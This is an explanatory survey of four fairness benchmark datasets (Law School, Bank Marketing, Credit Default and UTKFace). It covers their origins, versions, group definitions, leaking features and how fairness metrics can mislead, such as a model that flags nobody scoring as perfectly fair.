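Researchers also use the name Law School for data unrelated to the 1991 students. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools, mostly from 2005 and 2006. It cites Wightman as the source, so a citation of Wightman is not enough to identify which data a paper used. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) predicts admission from 19,789 records that applicants entered on a website between 2013 and 2019. Readers could easily confuse that row count with 20,798.

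### How the base rates move

In Wightman's counts, the gap in pass rates depends a lot on the kind of pass and on which groups are compared. The table gives the gap between white students and the comparison group, which is also the demographic parity difference of a perfectly accurate classifier. The ratio is the comparison group's pass rate divided by the white rate.

| Comparison with white students | Gap, first attempt | Ratio, first attempt | Gap, eventual | Ratio, eventual |
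|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-white students | 20.1 points | 0.78 | 11.4 points | 0.88 |
| Black students | 30.5 points | 0.67 | 19.0 points | 0.80 |

A rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least 0.8. For the same students, a perfect classifier would fail this test on first-attempt results but pass it on eventual results, though only barely for Black students.

When later attempts at the bar exam are counted, the results of Black and white students look more equal by pass rate but less equal by the ratio of their failure rates. Black students failed 4.8 times as often as white students on the first attempt. Counting later attempts, they failed 6.7 times as often, because most white students who failed at first passed later.

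### What "non-white" hides

In Wightman's table, Black students were 36% of non-white students but 49% of the non-white students who failed the bar exam on their first attempt. Asian American students were 25% of non-white students and 17% of those who failed. Merging all non-white students into one group reduces the measured gap in first-attempt pass rates from 30.5 percentage points between white and Black students to 20.1 between white and non-white students.

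This also makes it easy for a fairness method to look successful. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts every student's first-attempt result, and a researcher then changes it to pass every non-white student who is not Black. The pass rate of the merged group rises from 72% to 86%, and the gap with white students falls to about 6 points, but the classifier still passes only 61% of Black students.

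*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, or its source, probably counted Hispanic students as white. The paper gives the racial shares as 88.2% white, 6% African American, 4% Asian and 1.8% other. The "other" share is too small to include Hispanic students, who make up 4.5% of Wightman's table. White and Hispanic students together make up 88.1% of that table, which nearly matches the paper's white share.

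Wightman's separate groups do not fully solve the problem, because some are very small. Only 107 American Indian students took the exam, and 36 of them failed on their first attempt. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) analyzed only white and Black students because the data did not make clear how much the other groups had benefited from preferential admission.

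### Everyone in the data had already been admitted

The data cover students who had enrolled at 163 of the 172 law schools the Council had invited, although *FairPFN* (2024) describes them as records of about 30,000 applicants to top US law schools. The data leave out people whom every law school rejected, and nobody knows whether those people would have passed the bar exam.

A model trained on these students may therefore be wrong about applicants. If a school admits people who have either a high LSAT score or outstanding references, every admitted student with a low score has outstanding references. Low scorers in the data then do better than low-scoring applicants would in general. Because the file has no column for references, the model underestimates how much a low score matters.

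Schools may also have selected students differently by race. Wightman found that students of color entered with significantly lower LSAT scores and college grades than white students, and argued that their eventual pass rates justified looking beyond those measures. A Black student and a white student with the same LSAT score may therefore have been admitted for different reasons, so it is hard to attribute a difference in their results to race.

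*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) used the students to simulate admission to a top law school. It scored each student as 0.6 × college grades + 0.4 × LSAT and admitted everyone above 20.8, which was 0.06% of non-white women and 2.25% of the other students. Grades go up to 4 and LSAT scores up to 48, so grades add at most 2.4 points to the total and the LSAT up to 19.2. The simulation therefore depends almost entirely on LSAT scores, even though grades have the larger weight. It also applies this test to people whom real law schools had chosen using other criteria as well.

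The data lost more students after admission. Black students made up 6.8% of the study's participants at the start but only 5.9% of those with bar results, mainly because they withdrew from law school at a higher rate. The common file has 9% fewer white students and 13% fewer non-white students than Wightman's table. Its 72.3% pass rate covers only non-white students who were admitted, graduated, took the exam and had complete records, so it does not measure how likely a non-white student entering law school was to become a lawyer.

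### Features that arrive too late

Four of the eleven features in the common file, including third-year class rank, exist only after a student has spent at least a year in law school, and two of those four exist only at or near the end. A school therefore can't use them to decide whom to admit. A classifier that uses all eleven can predict bar results shortly before the exam, when a school could still offer extra teaching to students at risk. Its fairness and accuracy on that task don't show how fair or accurate an admission decision would be.

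Papers do not always distinguish these uses. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* suggests that universities might award scholarships based on the likelihood of passing the bar exam, but its features include grades from all of law school. A university would have those grades too late for a scholarship to pay for the student's studies.

The late features are the most informative. Wightman found that passing the bar exam at the first attempt had a correlation of 0.41 with law school grades (adjusted for differences between schools), 0.30 with LSAT scores and 0.18 with undergraduate grades. Removing the late columns makes the task more realistic but leaves the classifier with much weaker predictors.

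Law school grades also partly reflect what happened to students after they enrolled. *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (Clydesdale, 2004), a reanalysis of all 27,478 participants, found that law schools widened the academic differences that existed between racial groups at entry, and that these differences then affected bar results. A classifier that uses final grades as a neutral measure of ability will carry any unequal treatment in law school into its predictions.

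## What is in the bank marketing data, and how can one dataset be used seven ways?

Bank Marketing records phone calls in which a Portuguese bank offered its clients a term deposit, a savings product that ties up money for a fixed period in return for interest. The task is to predict whether the client subscribed. The usual version has 45,211 rows. As with Law School, more than one file goes by this name, and researchers compare different groups of clients.

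### From 79,354 contacts to 45,211 rows

*Using Data Mining for Bank Direct Marketing*, by Moro, Laureano and Cortez, gives the best account of where the rows come from. The bank's call center ran 17 campaigns between May 2008 and November 2010, when the financial crisis was pushing European banks to attract deposits. Agents made 79,354 contacts, and the researchers then reduced the data twice.

| Stage | Contacts | Subscriptions | Share subscribing |
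|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 79,354 | 6,499 | 8.2% |
| Contacts with a clear yes or no | 55,817 | 6,499 | 11.6% |
| Rows without missing values | 45,211 | 5,289 | 11.7% |

The first cut removed 23,537 contacts, almost 30% of the total. These included calls that nobody answered, calls that reached a fax machine, and calls where the client asked the bank to call back. The dataset's base rate therefore describes people who gave a definite answer, not everyone the bank tried to reach. The second cut removed 10,606 rows, of which 11.4% were subscriptions, so it barely changed the base rate. Deleting incomplete rows from Adult, by contrast, removes mostly people with lower incomes.

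A model that predicts every client will refuse is right 88.3% of the time. Published accuracies on this dataset are often close to 90%, only slightly better than that baseline. For example, *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.97% accuracy for a logistic regression trained with strong differential privacy (ε = 1) on a slightly smaller version of the data.

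Moro and colleagues also dropped 29 of their 58 features, including the client's sex. They expected sex to add little to the predictions because a chart showed that men and women subscribed at almost the same rate. They acknowledged that such a chart could miss an effect of sex in combination with another feature. Dropping it was reasonable for a marketing model, but it means nobody can use the public data to check for unequal treatment of men and women. Even with equal subscription rates, a model could identify a larger share of male subscribers than of female ones.

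### Two files and a wrong date

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) page offers four files, two of which are 10% samples for slow algorithms. The other two matter to fairness research, and they differ in row count and in other ways.

| | 45,211-row file | 41,188-row file |
|---|---|---|
| File name | bank-full | bank-additional-full |
| Features | 16 | 20 |
| Account balance | Included | Absent |
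| National economic indicators | None | Five |
| Education | 4 categories | 8 categories |
| Marital status | Married, single, divorced | Married, single, divorced, unknown |
| Day of the last call | Day of the month | Day of the week |
| Code for no earlier campaign contact | −1 | 999 |

The column in the table's last row counts the days since the bank last contacted the client in an earlier campaign, with a special code for new clients. A model trained on these codes as ordinary numbers will treat a new client as someone the bank called 999 days ago in one file and −1 days ago in the other. The archive's page is also confusing, because its table of variables mixes the two files, listing the account balance from the larger and the education categories from the smaller.

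In both files, "divorced" includes widowed people. The archive reports no missing values, but several columns use "unknown" as a category.

Sources also disagree about when the data were collected. Le Quy and colleagues date them to 2008–2013, and Simson and colleagues place the calls in the late 2010s. The documentation for the 41,188-row file, *Bank Marketing (with social/economic context)* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014), gives May 2008 to November 2010, the same period as the 17 campaigns. The 2013 end date belongs to the paper most researchers cite for the data, *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014), which analyzed 52,944 contacts up to June 2013. The bank's full data never became public, partly because of privacy concerns.

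The missing years matter because the clients' behavior changed. Over the whole period, 12.4% of contacts led to a subscription, but in the last year, from July 2012, about 40% did. In their 2014 paper, Moro and colleagues' best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.929 when they split the older data at random. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen subscriber above a randomly chosen non-subscriber, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained the model on past calls and tested it on newer ones, its AUC fell to 0.794. A random split of the public files has the same weakness, since the model trains on calls from the same weeks as its test calls. The rows are in date order, so a researcher can split them by time instead.

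Each row sums up one client's contacts in one campaign, and three columns record what happened in earlier campaigns, so the same client can appear in several rows. The files have no client number to link those rows. A privacy guarantee that protects one row at a time is weaker for clients with several rows. Ignoring δ, a client with three rows could make a result up to 20 times as likely at ε = 1, compared with 2.7 times for a client with one row.

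### The column that arrives with the answer

Both files record the length of the last call in seconds. Le Quy and colleagues found that 98.5% of clients refused the deposit when the call lasted less than two minutes, while 48.4% accepted when it lasted more than ten minutes, about four times the average rate. This is probably because uninterested clients soon hang up, while those who want the deposit stay to discuss it.

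The bank cannot know a call's duration before making the call, and by the time the call ends it already knows the outcome. A call with a duration of zero always has the outcome "no". In the dataset's documentation, Moro and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the duration column from any realistic model and keeping it only for benchmarks.

In the original study of the 17 campaigns, the best model had an AUC of 0.938, and call length was its strongest input. Moro and colleagues concluded that managers could ask their agents to make longer calls. But if calls run long because the client is interested in the deposit, keeping an uninterested client on the phone won't sell many deposits. In their 2014 paper, Moro and colleagues stated that models relying on call length "cannot be used for prediction". They replaced it with the length of earlier calls to the same client in the same campaign,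 which the bank knows before it calls again.

In Bank Marketing, the length of a call is known only when the call ends, at the same time as the outcome. Law School has a similar problem with grades that come too late for an admission decision, but those grades exist before the bar exam. If a fairness experiment keeps call length as a feature, its equal opportunity difference compares how well the model recognizes sales that have already happened in each group. A bank deciding whom to call would want to know how many future subscribers in each group the model would find.

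### Age, marital status and a 40,004-row version

Without sex or race in the files, researchers mostly use age and marital status as sensitive attributes. Le Quy and colleagues give these counts for the larger file:

| Attribute | Group | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 to 60 | 43,214 | 95.6% |
| Age | Under 25 or over 60 | 1,997 | 4.4% |
| Marital status | Married | 27,214 | 60.2% |
| Marital status | Not married | 17,997 | 39.8% |

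As in Adult, the smaller age group mixes the young with the old, and the group "not married" combines young single people with widows. The smaller age group also has very few people to measure. A test set with a fifth of the rows would include about 400 of them. At the average subscription rate, about 47 would be subscribers, so one changed prediction among them would move the group's true positive rate by about two percentage points.

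Le Quy and colleagues also built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend on which, and found no link from age or marital status to subscription. This is weak evidence that the groups subscribe at equal rates, because their method penalizes complicated diagrams and a group with 4.4% of the rows has little influence on the result.

Yang and colleagues use a version with 40,004 rows, in which the two marital groups have a ratio of 2.13 to 1. They do not explain why it has 5,207 fewer rows than the full file, but the ratio gives a strong hint. Deleting rows at random would have left the ratio near the original 27,214 / 17,997 = 1.51. Deleting only unmarried clients gives:

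40,004 − 27,214 = 12,790

27,214 / 12,790 = 2.13

Rounding leaves little room for another explanation. A ratio between 2.125 and 2.135 means that the new file's larger group has between 27,203 and 27,243 clients, so at most 11 of the missing rows can be married clients. Since the original file has only three marital categories, the simplest explanation is that someone removed the divorced and widowed clients and compared married clients with single ones. If so, the fairness test left out 11.5% of the rows, and a reader could discover this only by doing the division.

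### Is a phone call a benefit?

A positive prediction in this dataset means that the bank should call the client, who may not want the call, whereas a loan applicant wants a positive prediction.

Moro and colleagues designed their 2014 model to reduce the number of calls. The bank was calling every client in its database, and the researchers estimated that calling only the half the model ranked highest would still reach 79% of subscribers. They listed less stress and intrusion for clients as another advantage. The data support their concern, since the bank contacted a single client up to 63 times in one campaign.

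On the other hand, the deposits paid good interest, so someone who would have subscribed might be sorry to miss the offer. Clients who weren't called could still find out about it, because the bank also showed it on its online banking site and agents mentioned it to clients who phoned about something else.

Equalized odds measures missed offers and unwanted calls separately. The true positive rate is the share of interested clients who get a call, so a gap between groups means one group misses more offers it would have accepted. The false positive rate is the share of uninterested clients who get a call, so a gap means the bank bothers one group more. Demographic parity counts wanted and unwanted calls together, so a 10-point difference could mean the bank is favoring a group or pestering it.

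The bank and its clients also weigh mistakes differently. The bank bought phone time in bundles and badly needed deposits, so Moro and colleagues recommended accepting some wasted calls in return for more sales. Those calls cost the bank little but took up the time of clients who didn't want them. Yang and colleagues label the larger marital group, which must be the married clients, as "advantaged". Whether that label is right depends on whether one takes the bank's view or the clients' view.

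Because the bank called everyone, its records include answers from clients whom a selective model would have excluded. This is an advantage for research over Law School, which has no bar results for people whom every school rejected. The main gap in the bank's data is the 30% of contacts that ended without a clear answer.

### Nine papers, seven combinations

Nine of the papers in Simson and colleagues' 2024 audit of 280 experiments used Bank Marketing. The audit records three choices made in each paper before any model was trained.

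| Choice | What the nine papers did |
|---|---|
| File | Used the 45,211-row file or the 41,188-row file |
| Sensitive attribute | Used age, marital status or job; one paper used both age and job |
| Grouping | Split age into two groups in three different ways, most often 25 to 59 against everyone else |

The nine papers made these choices in seven different combinations, so at least five papers used a combination that no other paper did. Of the 36 possible pairs of papers, at most three tested on the same data with the same groups.

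Seven is a cautious count. One paper didn't explain how it grouped clients by age, so Simson and colleagues assumed that it used the most common method. They also merged two methods that differed only in where they put 60-year-olds, and ignored differences in the features that papers gave their models.

To find out whether the choices matter, they trained 13 models on each of the seven combinations. Twelve were the default models of AutoGluon, a program that builds and tunes classifiers automatically, and the other was a logistic regression. The models could use every column except the sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues scored each model on ten different splits of the data into training and test sets, using two measures:

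- The F1 score measures how well a model finds the subscribers. It is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), where precision is the share of predicted subscribers who really subscribed and recall is the true positive rate. It suits data with few positives, because a constant predictor that expects only refusals finds no subscribers and scores zero.
- The equalized odds difference measures fairness. Here it is only the gap in true positive rates, so it does not count unwanted calls.

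They then ranked the 13 models within each combination, once by each measure, and compared the rankings between combinations using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The rankings by F1 score largely agreed across combinations, with a mean correlation of 0.747. The rankings by equalized odds difference had a mean correlation of 0.04, and some pairs of combinations had negative correlations. One model was the second-fairest in one combination and the second-least fair in another. The choice of combination had little effect on which model ranked as most accurate, but it almost entirely determined which ranked as fairest, and many papers don't describe the decisions behind that choice.

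Part of the contrast comes from the design of the experiment. Changing the sensitive attribute from age to marital status leaves the clients and their answers the same and changes only a column or two of the features, so there was little reason for the F1 rankings to change. The fairness rankings, however, are based on different groups each time. A model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike, so we would expect the fairness rankings to disagree somewhat even if the measurements were perfect.

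Chance probably explains some of the rest. Within a combination, the best and worst models differed by only 0.10 on average in their equalized odds difference. With about 47 subscribers in the smaller age group's test data, sampling error could easily shift that group's true positive rate by 0.07. All 13 models are tested on the same clients, which cancels some of this error, but the remainder could still reorder models this close together. Simson and colleagues found that rankings by demographic parity difference were more stable than those by equalized odds. They point out that demographic parity is calculated from everyone in the test set, whereas the true positive rate is calculated only from the subscribers. Ranking the models on two different splits within one combination would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

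Either explanation makes the results hard to generalize. If the rankings differ because the groups differ, we can learn little about marital status from a result for age. If they differ by chance, the result may not hold even for the same groups.

Simson and colleagues repeated the experiment with methods designed to make predictions fairer, taken from a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues. This time they ranked the methods by accuracy and by the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates. The fairness rankings were again unstable. This is more worrying than the instability for ordinary models, because researchers use such rankings to show that a new fairness method beats older ones.

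## What is in the credit default data, and why can a useless model look perfectly fair on it?

Credit Default describes 30,000 credit card clients of a large Taiwanese bank in 2005. The task is to predict who would default, meaning miss the payment due the next month. Researchers still use the data, sometimes in part. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), for example, compares men and women on 7,000 rows. The positive outcome here is a default, rather than something people want as in Law School and most uses of Adult, and this changes the meaning of some fairness measures.

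### A bank in a debt crisis

The data come from Yeh and Lien (2009), a comparison of data mining methods for forecasting default. Taiwanese banks had tried to win market share by giving cards to people who did not qualify for them, and many cardholders then borrowed more than they could repay. This helps explain why 22% of the clients defaulted in a single month. Because that rate comes from a crisis, it is a poor guide to card lending in normal times.

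Yeh and Lien's paper reports 25,000 clients, of whom 5,529 defaulted. But the public file, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), has 30,000 clients, and OpenML counts 6,636 defaults in it. The default rate is 22.12% in both. The repository's description repeats the paper's abstract and does not mention the extra 5,000 clients.

Yeh and Lien compared six prediction methods, training them on one random part of the data and testing them on the other. They argued that the error rate is a poor measure when most clients pay, and preferred the area ratio. To calculate it, a researcher ranks clients from riskiest to safest and checks how quickly the defaulters turn up when working down the list. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. (The area ratio equals 2 × AUC − 1.)

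| Method | Accuracy | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbors | 84% | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 83% | 0.54 |
| Classification tree | 83% | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 0.44 |
| Naive Bayes | 79% | 0.53 |
| Discriminant analysis | 74% | 0.43 |

K-nearest neighbors, which gives each client the most common outcome among similar clients, had the best accuracy but only the fourth-best area ratio. Discriminant analysis was less accurate than a constant predictor, which would be correct for 77.88% of clients. The paper misprints that figure as 87.88%, which would make all six methods look less accurate than the constant predictor.

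Yeh and Lien also checked whether a predicted probability of, for example, 30% meant that 30% of such clients would default. They sorted the test clients by predicted probability, calculated the actual default rate among each client and the 50 on either side, and fitted a line relating the actual rates to the predictions. A perfect model would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The neural network came close, with a slope of 0.998 and an intercept of 0.0145. Naive Bayes had a slope of 0.50, so when its predicted probability rose by 10 points, the actual default rate rose by only about 5.

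### Codes that nobody explained

The file has 23 features and no missing values, but some of its codes are undocumented. The ranges below come from Hugging Face's copy of the file, *credit card clients*, and from Le Quy and colleagues.

| Column | What it records | Documented values | Values in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT_BAL | Credit limit, including family members' cards | Taiwan dollars | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
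| SEX | Sex | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| EDUCATION | Level of education | 1 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| MARRIAGE | Marital status | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| AGE | Age | Years | 21 to 79 |
| PAY_0, PAY_2 to PAY_6 | Repayment status, September back to April | −1 and 1 to 9 | −2 to 8 |
| BILL_AMT1 to 6 | Monthly bill, September back to April | Taiwan dollars | −339,603 to 1,664,089 |
| PAY_AMT1 to 6 | Amount paid, September back to April | Taiwan dollars | 0 to 1,684,259 |

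The first client in the file is a married 24-year-old woman with a university education and a credit limit of 20,000 dollars. Her repayment status is −2 in April and May, −1 (paid on time) in June and July, and 2 (two months late) in August and September. The documentation doesn't explain the −2. The documented codes may not mean exactly what they appear to either, since it is hard to see how someone up to date in July could be two months late in August.

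Researchers interpret the undocumented repayment codes differently. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) take −2 to mean that the client did not use the card that month, and 0 to mean that the client carried a balance forward. *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023) changes −2 to −1, which groups clients who didn't use their cards with those who paid on time. This could matter a lot, because repayment status is among the strongest predictors in the file. Le Quy and colleagues found that default depended most directly on the July status and the credit limit.

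The education and marriage codes affect fewer people. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* lists education codes 5 and 6 as "unknown", while the other two papers put them under "others". *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* also labels marriage code 3 as divorced, although the documentation lists it as "others".

In *FAIRRET*, a framework for training fairer models, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) deleted 522 clients whose education was listed as "others" or had an undocumented code. Only 123 clients were in the "others" category, too few to measure fairness reliably. Clients with undocumented repayment codes probably far outnumber 522, so Buyl and colleagues presumably kept them. They also report 5,529 defaults, which is the count for the 25,000 clients in the original paper on the dataset, not the 30,000 in the file.

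### Who the groups are

| Attribute | Group | Clients | Share of clients | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 11,888 | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Sex | Women | 18,112 | 60.4% | 20.8% |
| Marital status | Married | 13,659 | 45.5% | – |
| Marital status | Single | 15,964 | 53.2% | – |
| Marital status | Others | 377 | 1.3% | – |

These figures come from Le Quy and colleagues. The 3.4-point gap between men and women is small compared with 19 points in Adult. It is also in the opposite direction from what researchers may expect. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* lists men as the privileged group, but men default more often. A method that enforces demographic parity between the sexes has to predict default for more women or fewer men than it otherwise would.

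Some researchers use education, marital status or age instead. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) uses age, after turning the file into a network that links similar clients. Buyl and colleagues use all four attributes. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the data to test accuracy but not fairness, on the grounds that the demographic columns are coarse and specific to Taiwan.

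As in Bank Marketing, the smallest groups contain very few positives. At the average default rate, a test set of 30% of the records would include only about 25 defaulters whose marital status is "others".

### When the positive outcome is bad

Hardt and colleagues illustrated equal opportunity with loans, where the positive outcome is repayment. The criterion then protects people who would repay by giving them the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which "grant" is the positive prediction.

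In Credit Default the positive outcome is default, so the true positive rate is the share of defaulters that the model catches. Equal opportunity means catching the same share of defaulters in each group. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default prediction, uses the term in this sense. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, which here are reliable clients whom the model wrongly marks as likely defaulters.

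Suppose a model catches 50% of the men who default and 40% of the women, and wrongly flags 10% of the reliable clients of each sex. With the real base rates, it flags 19.7% of all men and 16.2% of all women. A researcher can describe these same predictions in two ways:

| Measure | Positive = default | Positive = repays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 10 points | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference (larger gap) | 10 points | 10 points |
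| Demographic parity difference | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Ratio of positive prediction rates, women to men | 0.83 | 1.04 |

The model is either clearly unfair or perfectly fair by equal opportunity, depending on which outcome is labeled positive. Equalized odds gives the same result either way because it includes both error rates, and flipping the label only swaps them. The flip also reverses the sign of the demographic parity difference but doesn't change its size.

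Papers don't always make clear whether the positive label is good or bad for the client. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) tests fairness methods on five datasets. The positive label is good for the client in three of them (approval or good credit) and bad in the other two. "Equal opportunity" therefore protects reliable clients in some experiments and measures the detection of risky ones in others. The paper also describes the positive class in Credit Default as "default payment (value 0)", although the file codes default as 1. The reported class ratio shows that the positive class is default, so the 0 is probably a slip, but copying it into code would flip the label.

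### A perfect score for catching nobody

Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of 15 datasets, using 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing. For Credit Default the test part had 9,000 clients, and the model predicted that none of them would default. From its accuracy, we can work out how many did:

| | Predicted to default | Predicted not to default |
|---|---|---|
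| Defaulted | 0 | 1,960 |
| Did not default | 0 | 7,040 |

The scores follow directly:

Accuracy = 7,040 / 9,000 = 78.2%

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (true positive rate + true negative rate) = ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5

Demographic parity difference = 0 − 0 = 0

Equalized odds difference = |0 − 0| + |0 − 0| = 0

The model treats men and women identically because it makes the same prediction for everyone. A bank that relied on it would lend to every client, which is close to the practice Yeh and Lien blamed for the crisis. Le Quy and colleagues list these zeros among the best fairness results in their survey, and separately note that the balanced accuracy is among the worst. The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a fourth, about promotions in a US fire department, the equalized odds difference was also zero, but the model got every prediction right, so the fairness score alone cannot distinguish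 a perfect model from a useless one.

The logistic regression had still learned something. Le Quy and colleagues also calculated ABROCA, which compares the groups' true positive rates at every possible cut-off instead of only the one the model uses. It was 0.022, an average gap of 2.2 points between men and women. The model must therefore have given clients different probabilities of default, but none reached the cut-off for predicting default, normally 50%. A lower cut-off would have caught some defaulters, and the model's gaps would probably no longer have been zero.

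A fairness score therefore needs a measure of usefulness beside it. Accuracy is a weak choice because a constant predictor scores well on it, as in Adult and Bank Marketing. A model that never predicts default has an F1 score of 0 if default is the positive outcome and about 0.88 if repayment is, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 either way.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari's *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) is an example of how this can go wrong. They trained 12 models on Credit Default, described accuracies of 76% to 78% as high, and found gaps between men and women close to zero. They concluded that the models met standard fairness criteria but still had hidden bias, because another model could partly infer a client's sex from the remaining columns. That model's AUC was at most 0.65, which is better than guessing but too low to identify sex reliably.

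But a constant predictor would be about as accurate as Navya and colleagues' best models. Their 12 models may still be useful, because they trained them on rebalanced data, which often lowers accuracy while helping a model find more defaulters. Without balanced accuracy or a true positive rate, though, a reader can't tell whether the gaps are small because the models treat groups equally or because they rarely predict default.

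Changing the fairness measure only partly helps. Buyl and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate and measure how far the result is from 1. If a model flags 30% of men and 20% of women, halving both rates cuts the ordinary gap from 10 points to 5 but leaves their measure unchanged. A model therefore can't improve its score just by flagging fewer people. When the overall rate is zero, they can't divide by it, so they use the group's own rate instead, which is also zero. This rarely happens in training because their models output probabilities above zero, but a model that flags nobody would still get a perfect score.

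### What 82% accuracy buys

Yeh and Lien's logistic regression reached 82% on data from the same bank, so the method can do better. The difference may come from the scale of the columns. Bills run into the hundreds of thousands while repayment codes stay below ten, and logistic regression can train poorly if nobody rescales the columns first.

Even the small step from 78% to 82% accuracy requires a model to find a minimum number of defaulters. Compared with predicting no defaults, each defaulter the model catches adds one correct answer, and each reliable client it wrongly flags removes one. To reach 82% on the 30,000 clients, it needs about 1,240 more correct flags than wrong ones. It must therefore catch at least about 19% of the 6,636 defaulters and have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.59.

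The real figure for Yeh and Lien's model could be somewhat lower. Five of their six methods made fewer errors on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual and may mean that the test data happened to contain fewer defaulters. Even so, a model that catches some defaulters can catch a different share of male defaulters than of female ones. If models were ranked by fairness score alone, it would probably come below the one that caught none.

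## What is in UTKFace, and how far can its labels be trusted?

UTKFace contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with age, gender and ethnicity. A computer program estimated these labels from the photographs and a person then checked them, whereas people or institutions reported the outcomes in the four datasets above.

### From an aging program to a public dataset

UTKFace grew out of work on simulated aging. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017) presented a program that takes a picture of a face and generates pictures of the same person at other ages. Earlier methods usually learned from several photographs of each person at different ages, which are hard to collect. This program needs only one photograph per person and a rough age for training, so it could learn from faces on the web.

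About 3,000 of the images came from two existing datasets, Morph and CACD, which have few babies or very old people. To fill the gaps, another 7,670 were collected from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby" and "15 years old". Each person's age and gender were estimated from the caption or with an age-estimation program. The final set had 10,670 faces of people aged up to 80, spread evenly across genders and ages.

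The public dataset is about twice as large as the set of 10,670 faces in the paper. AICIP, the research group at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, that released it, says that the ages range from 0 to 116 and that all the images came from the internet. It does not explain how the public dataset relates to the paper's set, and the two are easy to confuse. *The 28 Computer Vision Datasets Used in Algorithmic Fairness Research* (LaChance and Fabris, 2022) describes UTKFace as about 20,000 faces from Morph and CACD plus some web images, which resembles the makeup of the paper's set more than AICIP's account of the public one.

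Each file name contains the image's labels for age, gender and race, in that order. An image whose name starts with 25_1_3 is labelled as a 25-year-old Indian woman. The rest of the name is the date and time the image was added to the collection, not when the photograph was taken.

### Who decided how old these people are?

AICIP estimated age, gender and ethnicity with a program called DEX, and a human annotator "double checked" the results. Researchers at ETH Zurich built DEX to estimate age from a single photograph. Their page for *IMDB-WIKI*, the dataset they released with DEX, distinguishes real age from apparent age, which is the age other people would guess. An annotator who has only the photograph can check only the apparent age, so a label of 34 means that the person looks about 34.

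The source of the ethnicity labels is less clear. IMDB-WIKI has labels for age and gender but apparently none for ethnicity, so it is hard to see how DEX could have learned to estimate ethnicity. AICIP does not explain this. The annotator may have assigned most of these labels.

Later papers sometimes overstate the quality of the labels. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) refers to "exact age labels" and "self-reported race labels", although AICIP's own account is that the people in the photographs did not supply any of the labels.

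This affects what a test on UTKFace measures. Suppose DEX overestimates the age of people in one ethnic group and the annotator doesn't correct the smaller errors. A new model that makes the same mistake will score better on that group than a model that gets their ages right.

### Five groups and two swapped digits

The most common cleaned file has 23,705 faces. Yang and colleagues list the sizes of the five groups without naming them, so the names below assume that the sizes follow the order of AICIP's ethnicity codes.

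| Code | Group | Faces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | 10,078 | 42.5% |
| 1 | Black | 4,526 | 19.1% |
| 2 | Asian | 3,434 | 14.5% |
| 3 | Indian | 3,975 | 16.8% |
| 4 | Others | 1,692 | 7.1% |

Yang and colleagues give the total as 27,305 instead of 23,705, swapping the 3 and the 7 and overstating the count by 3,600 faces.

Like the tabular datasets, UTKFace exists in several versions. Danışman (2021), in *Bagging ensemble for deep learning based gender recognition using test-time augmentation*, reports 24,104 images, while *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) reports 23,070. The version that Yang and colleagues use, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, has gray images of 48 by 48 pixels, while the images in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* started at 200 by 200. The smaller images have less than 6% as many pixels and no color.

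The gender balance also depends on the version. In Danışman's count, 52% of the faces are men. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) leaves out "Others" and reports a training set that is 59% men. Dropping that group cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all 1,692 people in it were women, removing them from Danışman's count would raise the share of men only to 56%. The rest must come from some other choice in selecting the training images.

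### One set of photographs, several tasks

Yang and colleagues train a classifier to predict gender and treat ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, instead treat gender as the sensitive attribute and predict whether a person is over 35. *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age* (2020) compares age estimation results by race and gender. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) includes race among the attributes to predict.

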